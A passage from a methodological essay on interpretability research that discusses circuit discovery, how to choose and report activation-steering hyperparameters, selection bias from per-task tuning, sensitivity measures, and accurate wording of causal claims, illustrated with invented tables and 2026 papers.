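A better test would take accurate IOI circuits that support different claims and check whether each one's distinctive connections can replace the other's. Even if they can, some of the claims could still be false. For example, if a circuit in early layers and another in late layers are each enough for the task, the model may well have a single redundant mechanism, but a researcher who found only the first circuit would be wrong to say that the model does the task in early layers and not in late ones.

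Circuits may also differ because the model handles different prompts in different ways. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows that a faithful circuit can combine several mechanisms. A high average faithfulness score wouldn't reveal the mixture. The paper proposes grouping the prompts before looking for a circuit in each group.

*CIRCUS* (2026) runs circuit discovery under a family of settings and records how often each connection appears, to determine which connections to trust. Connections that keep appearing form the core, those that depend on the settings count as contingent, and the rest count as noise. The frequencies depend on which settings the researcher includes, so a connection that appears in 90% of runs doesn't have a 90% probability of belonging to the mechanism. The experiments cover only models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and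 short factual prompts.

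## When to keep one setting for all tasks, and how to report it

Few researchers can run every defensible version of an experiment, as a multiverse analysis does, so they have to decide which settings to try and which scores to report. The right choice depends on the claim, because searching over settings can be necessary for one claim but undermine another.

### Three averages from nine scores

Suppose a researcher tests a steering method on three tasks at three layers, with enough test words to make sampling error negligible. The accuracies in the table are invented.

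| Layer | Task A | Task B | Task C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60% | 40% | 30% | 43.3% |
| 12 | 50% | 55% | 50% | 51.7% |
| 16 | 20% | 45% | 65% | 43.3% |

With per-task tuning, the researcher uses layer 8 for task A, layer 12 for task B and layer 16 for task C, and the average is 60%. The best shared layer is layer 12, with an average of 51.7%.

The researcher can also choose each task's layer without using that task at all. Let Sₛ(ℓ) be the accuracy on task s at layer ℓ. For each task t, the researcher picks the layer with the highest total on the other tasks,

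ℓ₋ₜ = the layer ℓ that maximises Σ Sₛ(ℓ) over all tasks s ≠ t

and then measures the accuracy on t at that layer.

| Task left out | Average of the other two at layers 8, 12 and 16 | Layer chosen | Accuracy on the task left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35%, 52.5%, 55% | 16 | 20% |
| B | 45%, 50%, 42.5% | 12 | 55% |
| C | 50%, 52.5%, 32.5% | 12 | 50% |

The last column averages 41.7%.

The 60% average shows how well the method works when a researcher has labelled examples of every task and can search three layers for each. The 51.7% average shows how well a single layer can do on these three tasks, but the researcher needed all three to find that layer, so it doesn't estimate the score on a fourth. The 41.7% average estimates the score on a new task of the same kind when the researcher has no labelled examples of it and has to choose the layer using other tasks.

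An estimate from three tasks is rough. Here it is even lower than the 43.3% from using layer 8 or layer 16 throughout, because of task A. Layer 16 beat layer 12 by only 2.5 points on B and C, but on A it scored 30 points lower. A more cautious rule, picking the layer whose worst score on the other tasks is highest, selects layer 12 every time and averages 51.7%. However, a researcher who adopted that rule after seeing the table would be tuning it on the test tasks.

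### A rule for each kind of claim

| Claim | How to choose the settings |
|---|---|
| The effect exists, and it is plain at the default setting | Keep the default |
| One task responds more strongly than another | Use the same settings for both tasks, and show several |
| One mechanism serves many tasks | Share every hyperparameter that defines the mechanism |
| Any claim that rests on very few examples | Keep the default, or try a few widely spaced settings |
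| The method works where users have no labels | Choose the setting on other tasks |
| The effect does not exist | Search widely |
| The method cannot do better than this | Search until the best score stops rising |
| One method beats another | Tune both equally, and show both defaults |
| The method is ready for use | Tune on data like the data it will meet |

Each of these rules has a serious objection, and some of the objections change how the rule should work.

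### Where per-task tuning does harm

If the antonym vector raises accuracy from 2% to 30% at its default setting, searching for a better setting does not strengthen the claim that the effect exists, and it uses up examples and gives readers more decisions to check. But researchers can't know whether the default will show a clear effect until they run the experiment, and searching only when it fails gives them two chances of a false positive. If each stage has a 5% false-positive rate, the overall rate can be nearly 10%. To avoid this, they can plan both stages in advance, reserve unused words for the second, and limit the false-positive rate to 2.5% at each.

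Per-task tuning also makes effect sizes hard to compare across tasks, because selection bias is larger on smaller test sets. A shared setting avoids that problem, but the comparison then depends on which setting is chosen. In the invented example, task A looks twice as steerable as task C at layer 8 and less than a third as steerable at layer 16. The tasks hardly differ when each has its own best layer, with scores of 60%, 55% and 65%. The researcher can say that A responds more strongly than C at layer 8. To say that A is more steerable in general, they would need the same order at most settings, which the table doesn't show.

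Per-task tuning most weakens a claim that one mechanism serves many tasks, because the search may find a different mechanism for each task. The 60% average comes from three different layers, so it can't show that the tasks share a mechanism. But requiring identical settings could hide a mechanism that the tasks do share. For example, vectors of different lengths may need different strengths. The researcher should decide beforehand which hyperparameters are part of the claim. If the claim is that the same ten heads serve every task, the heads stay fixed while the strength can vary.

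With very few examples, a search can't reliably tell similar settings apart. If two settings have true accuracies of 45% and 50%, and each is tested on 20 words with independent errors, the search will pick the worse one about 38% of the time. This is a reason to keep the default, but the default may come from another model and fail completely. Twenty words are enough to detect that, because a setting with 10% accuracy will almost never beat one with 50%. So a researcher with few examples can still try three or four widely spaced settings, but not a fine grid.

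If users won't have labels, they can't reach the score that per-task tuning produces. In the example, they should expect about 41.7%, not 60%. Most users may be able to write 20 labeled examples in an hour, though, and an experiment meant for them should give the search 20 examples per task and no more.

### Where tuning is necessary

A null result at one setting is weak evidence, even at a sensible default such as the middle layer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), steering at the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B had no effect on any of five families of factual concepts, although the activations there contained the concepts. Steering was substantially more efficient for all five families at other layers, chosen using the paper's linear accessibility score, which is high where a concept already lines up with the model's output. In five models, the peak of this score correlated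 with the largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91.

A search through settings after a null result has no clear stopping point and may eventually produce an effect that the model doesn't normally use, as Makelov and colleagues' search did. The researcher should therefore set the range of settings in advance, confirm any success on new data, and claim a null result only for that range.

A claim that a method can't do better than a certain score is harder still, because no finite search can prove it. A researcher can at most show that the score has stopped rising. If repeatedly doubling the number of settings raised the held-out score by 5 points, then 2, then 0.2, more searching over the same hyperparameters probably won't help much, though adding a new one, such as the number of layers to steer, still could.

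Two methods need comparable tuning budgets before they can be ranked. But many users never tune anything, and comparing only tuned scores hides the advantage of a method that works well without tuning. A paper can avoid this by reporting default and tuned scores for both methods.

Before deployment, developers should tune for the model and task they will use, with data that resemble real inputs. *AmbiSteer* shows the risk of leaving some of those inputs out. It chose steering strengths using only ambiguous questions about images. When the researchers combined steering with a prompt, the model asked for clarification or listed the possible answers on 86.4% of ambiguous test questions, but also on 66.3% of clear ones. They had planned for this problem and added a classifier that reverses the steering on questions it judges to be clear. This lowered the rate to 17.0% on clear questions and 73.6%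 on ambiguous ones.

Inputs also change after deployment, so a setting that fits last month's data closely may do worse on next month's. If several settings score almost equally well, the safer choice is one where nearby settings also score well.

### Tuning practice in three papers from 2026

Recent steering papers differ in how much they tune for each task. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned both the number of activation entries to change, k, and the strength, α, searching from 1 to 100 for each. Their method, AUSteer, scales these individual entries instead of adding a whole vector to the model's activations. Across seven tasks and three models, the best α ranged from 8 to 100 and the best k from 2 to 100.

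These wide ranges don't prove that every task needs its own setting. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, accuracy varied by only about 1.5% for α between 20 and 50 and k between 64 and 100. Accuracy on MAWPS, a set of maths word problems, was similarly stable for α between 10 and 50 and k between 16 and 50. The α ranges overlap from 20 to 50, so one strength might have worked for both tasks, but the k ranges don't overlap. Feng and colleagues didn't test a shared setting.

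A smaller search that used only 50 to 100 validation examples per task was also tested. The table compares average accuracy on five tasks for Llama 2 7B Chat, where SADI is the best of the earlier steering methods.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No steering | 56.01% |
| SADI | 59.49% |
| AUSteer, small search | 61.03% |
| AUSteer, full search | 61.34% |

The small search kept most of the improvement, and on COPA it took about five minutes on one graphics processor. The paper doesn't specify which examples the researchers used to score the full search. If they used the test questions, selection bias could explain some of the remaining 0.31 points. Either way, the small search's score is safer to quote, provided its validation examples were separate from the test questions. The lead over SADI is less certain, because Feng and colleagues took SADI's scores on three of the five tasks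 from an earlier paper.

*AmbiSteer* uses the same layers throughout but tunes the steering strengths. To choose the layers, the researchers compared strengths of +1 and −1 at every layer. Averaged over three models and two datasets, the rate of the wanted behaviour differed most between the two strengths at layer 21 for steering at one layer, and at layers 20 to 24 for steering at five. The researchers then fixed those layers and tried eight strengths of each sign they needed. They excluded any strength that made more than 5% of the outputs repetitive, except in one case where every strength exceeded that limit.

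The researchers also chose the layers separately on each dataset, and the best layers on the clarification dataset were also the best for listing possible answers. This is a small test of choosing a setting on other tasks. The strengths didn't agree as well. For one model at layer 21, the best strength was 1.5 on the first dataset and 0.5 on the second, even though the researchers had rescaled the vectors to the same length for both.

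Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tried the same steering strengths on each trait but chose the final setting separately. They gave Llama 3.3 70B system prompts that told it to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. For simple steering with a fixed strength, they tried strengths 1 to 5 on both traits and later reused that range for a third trait, toxicity. For honesty and compassion, they chose the setting with the highest trait score that kept at least 90% of the normal coherence, which was layer 26 with strength 4 for honesty and layer 29 with strength 2 for compassion.

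They appear to have chosen the settings on the same prompts that produced their main scores, so those scores may be slightly too high. Their later tests avoid this problem by using the same settings in new situations. Two versions of their method that steer only when an activation looks dishonest raised the score on MASK, an honesty benchmark, from 53.6% to 81.2% and 75.5%, respectively. Steering the impostors in a game of deception raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% and 80%. These results are good evidence that the effect isn't specific to the prompts used for tuning.

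All three papers tuned the strength for each task, and the two that steered whole layers chose the same or similar layers for different behaviours. Tan and colleagues had also found that one layer suited many datasets. The best layers in Robertson and colleagues' searches on Llama 3.3 70B were much further apart, so a shared layer won't always work. Still, it is reasonable to start by choosing one layer on pooled tasks, then tune only the strength for each task by trying a few candidates on a small validation set. The researcher should abandon the shared layer if a task does badly at every strength.

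### What to report about the settings

A reader needs enough information to work out which question a score answers. For a steering or patching experiment, the report should include six things:

1. **How and when the researcher chose the setting.** A default needs a source, and a tuned setting needs a description of the data and the selection rule. The description should cover every hyperparameter, including those that seem minor. Herbster and colleagues found that steering all tokens at layer 26 with strength 4 gave an honesty score of 75, while steering only the generated tokens at the same layer and strength gave 38.
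2. **How many settings the researcher tried, and over what range.** The count should include abandoned attempts and any search used to build the vector. A restricted range needs a reason. For example, Hundia and colleagues state that they started at layer 10 because earlier work had found little effect in the first and last layers.
3. **The scores for the full sweep.** A plot or table of all of them shows whether the best setting belongs to a broad region or is an isolated peak. It also lets readers calculate a shared-setting average that the paper left out.
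4. **Default and tuned scores side by side.** The difference shows how much the result depends on the search.
5. **Held-out scores.** The researcher should also say which choices used the test data, if any did.
6. **Sensitivity to small changes.** This means the scores at neighbouring layers and strengths, with the text quality at each.

*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) is a good example of the fourth item. It steers models that control robots, and a full search would test up to 152 settings per task. The paper uses a statistic computed from the activations to choose one layer for all tasks, narrows down a second hyperparameter in a similar way, and searches over a few strengths. It also runs the full search and reports both results. The smaller search reached 93% of the best setting's success rate while testing 3% to 8% of the settings. Selection bias may have inflated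 the best setting's score, so the true percentage could be higher than 93%.

For the fifth item, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) discloses a flaw in its procedure. It chooses two hyperparameters by cross-validation but takes whichever steering strength scores highest. It states that the strength is "not itself cross-validated", so readers can allow for some upward error in the scores. It also lists the strength for every concept, which shows how much the strengths vary.

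Even a complete description can differ from what the code does. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that reruns interpretability experiments, and tested it on 30 pieces of research. More than 90% failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check, such as whether the evidence supported the conclusions. In one case, a circuit's score rose from 0.66 to 0.72 on replication because the original analysis had used only a subset of the examples.

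These failure rates don't describe published research in general, because AI agents had produced 20 of the 30 pieces and an item counted as failed if any of three runs failed it. But the changed score shows why researchers should release their code and data and state how they selected the examples. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a lighter check, using a language model to check a circuit explanation for explicit evidence on each checklist item. This could catch a missing ablation test or an unreported threshold, but it would probably miss an unmentioned subset of examples. When Bai and colleagues removed their system's access to the code or its ability to run it, agreement with human experts fell from over 80% to about 45%.

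### Measuring sensitivity to the setting

Barez and colleagues propose a single number for the sixth item. If Ω is the set of settings tested and M(ω) is the result at setting ω, then

HP-Sensitivity = [max M(ω) − min M(ω)] / mean of M(ω)

with the maximum, minimum and mean taken over all settings in Ω. Lower values mean that the result depends less on the setting.

In the invented example, the sensitivity for task A is (60 − 20) / 43.3, or 0.92. It is 0.32 for task B and 0.72 for task C. Averaging the three tasks at each layer first gives a sensitivity of only (51.7 − 43.3) / 46.1, or 0.18, because losses on one task offset gains on another. Reporting only the 0.18 would make the method look robust when two of the three tasks depend heavily on the layer, so the researcher should calculate the sensitivity for each task.

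The measure also depends on which settings the researcher includes. If task A scored 0% at layer 24, adding that layer would raise its sensitivity from 0.92 to 1.85. Testing only layers 7 to 9 would probably lower the sensitivity. Barez and colleagues intend the measure for reasonable variations, but researchers can disagree about what is reasonable, so the sensitivity is hard to interpret without the range of settings tested.

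Chance errors also raise the measured sensitivity. Suppose every setting has a true accuracy of 50% and the researcher tests each on 100 different words. With three settings, the highest and lowest scores will differ by about 8.5 points on average, which gives a sensitivity of 0.17. With ten settings, the difference is about 15 points and the sensitivity is 0.31. A researcher who tests more settings can therefore make an equally robust result look more fragile. The measure also becomes unstable when the average result is close to zero, as it often is when most settings have no effect.

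For these reasons, the number works best as a summary beside the full sweep. The drop in score one step away from the chosen setting is often more useful. Herbster and colleagues found that fixed-strength steering, at its best setting, did about as well as their two selective methods, but got much worse when the layer or strength changed slightly. A table of best scores would not show this difference, which matters to anyone who can't calibrate the method exactly. Barez and colleagues also recommend reporting fragile findings alongside robust ones.

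### Wording a proof of concept

A careful experiment can still mislead if its description claims too much. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 186 claims from 50 papers on the insides of models. They compared each claim's wording with the method behind it, using three levels from the theory of causation:

- **Association:** two things occur together. A probe provides this kind of evidence.
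- **Intervention:** changing one thing changes another, on average, under the tested conditions. Steering, patching and ablation provide this.
- **Counterfactual:** a particular output would have been different if something inside the model had been different. The audit also put claims that a mechanism is necessary or unique at this level.

Of the 185 scorable claims, 53.5% could be read as stronger than their evidence (95% confidence interval 44% to 63%). Most of these were one level too high, such as an activation-patching result described as "the circuit" for a task, but 12.4% of all claims were two levels too high, such as a probe result described as showing what the model "encodes". The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain it. A stricter count, which excused claims that only followed common usage, gave 47.0%.

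"About half" is a rough figure. Claude Opus 4.5 made the original judgements under human oversight, and when seven language models repeated them from fixed instructions, their rates ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. The audit also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". The paper is inconsistent about "encodes" itself, which counts as a claim at the highest level in the audit instructions but appears in the checklist for authors as an example of association ("X encodes Y"). Joshi and colleagues stress that the audit measures how readers could take the wording, and warn against using it as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy.

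The audit didn't examine how researchers chose their settings, so a claim could pass even if they had tried many settings without reporting them. An accurate description must use a verb that fits the method and state the conditions that produced the result. The next table applies both requirements to invented results.

| Result | Wording that claims too much | Accurate wording |
|---|---|---|
| Steering works at a default setting | "The vector controls the model's use of antonyms" | "Adding the vector at layer 9 with strength 1, which we fixed in advance, raised antonym accuracy on 100 new words from 2% to 30%" |
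| A probe is accurate | "The model encodes antonymy at layer 9" | "A linear probe can identify antonym prompts from activations at layer 9" |
| Removing ten heads lowers accuracy | "We found the antonym circuit" | "Replacing the outputs of these ten heads with their averages lowered antonym accuracy; other heads may also contribute" |
| A search finds nothing | "The model has no antonym direction" | "This vector did not raise antonym accuracy at any of the 280 settings we tried" |
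| Per-task tuning gives 60% | "The method reaches 60% across tasks" | "The method averages 60% with a layer chosen for each task on labelled examples, and 51.7% with one layer for all three" |

People who decide whether a model is safe to use also read abstracts. Specialists may understand "controls" as shorthand, but these readers can't be expected to know that it means "changed the answer 28 percentage points more often at one layer". The longer wording helps them, even if some researchers find it dull. A title can stay short if the abstract gives the setting, the comparison and the score.

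The first row of the table needs the result for a control vector to be a complete proof of concept. The researcher could add, "A random vector of the same length, added at the same layer, gave 3%." They could also say that 30% is the score at one untuned setting and that tuning might raise it. To claim that the vector works "robustly" or "across settings", they would need to test other settings and report those scores too.
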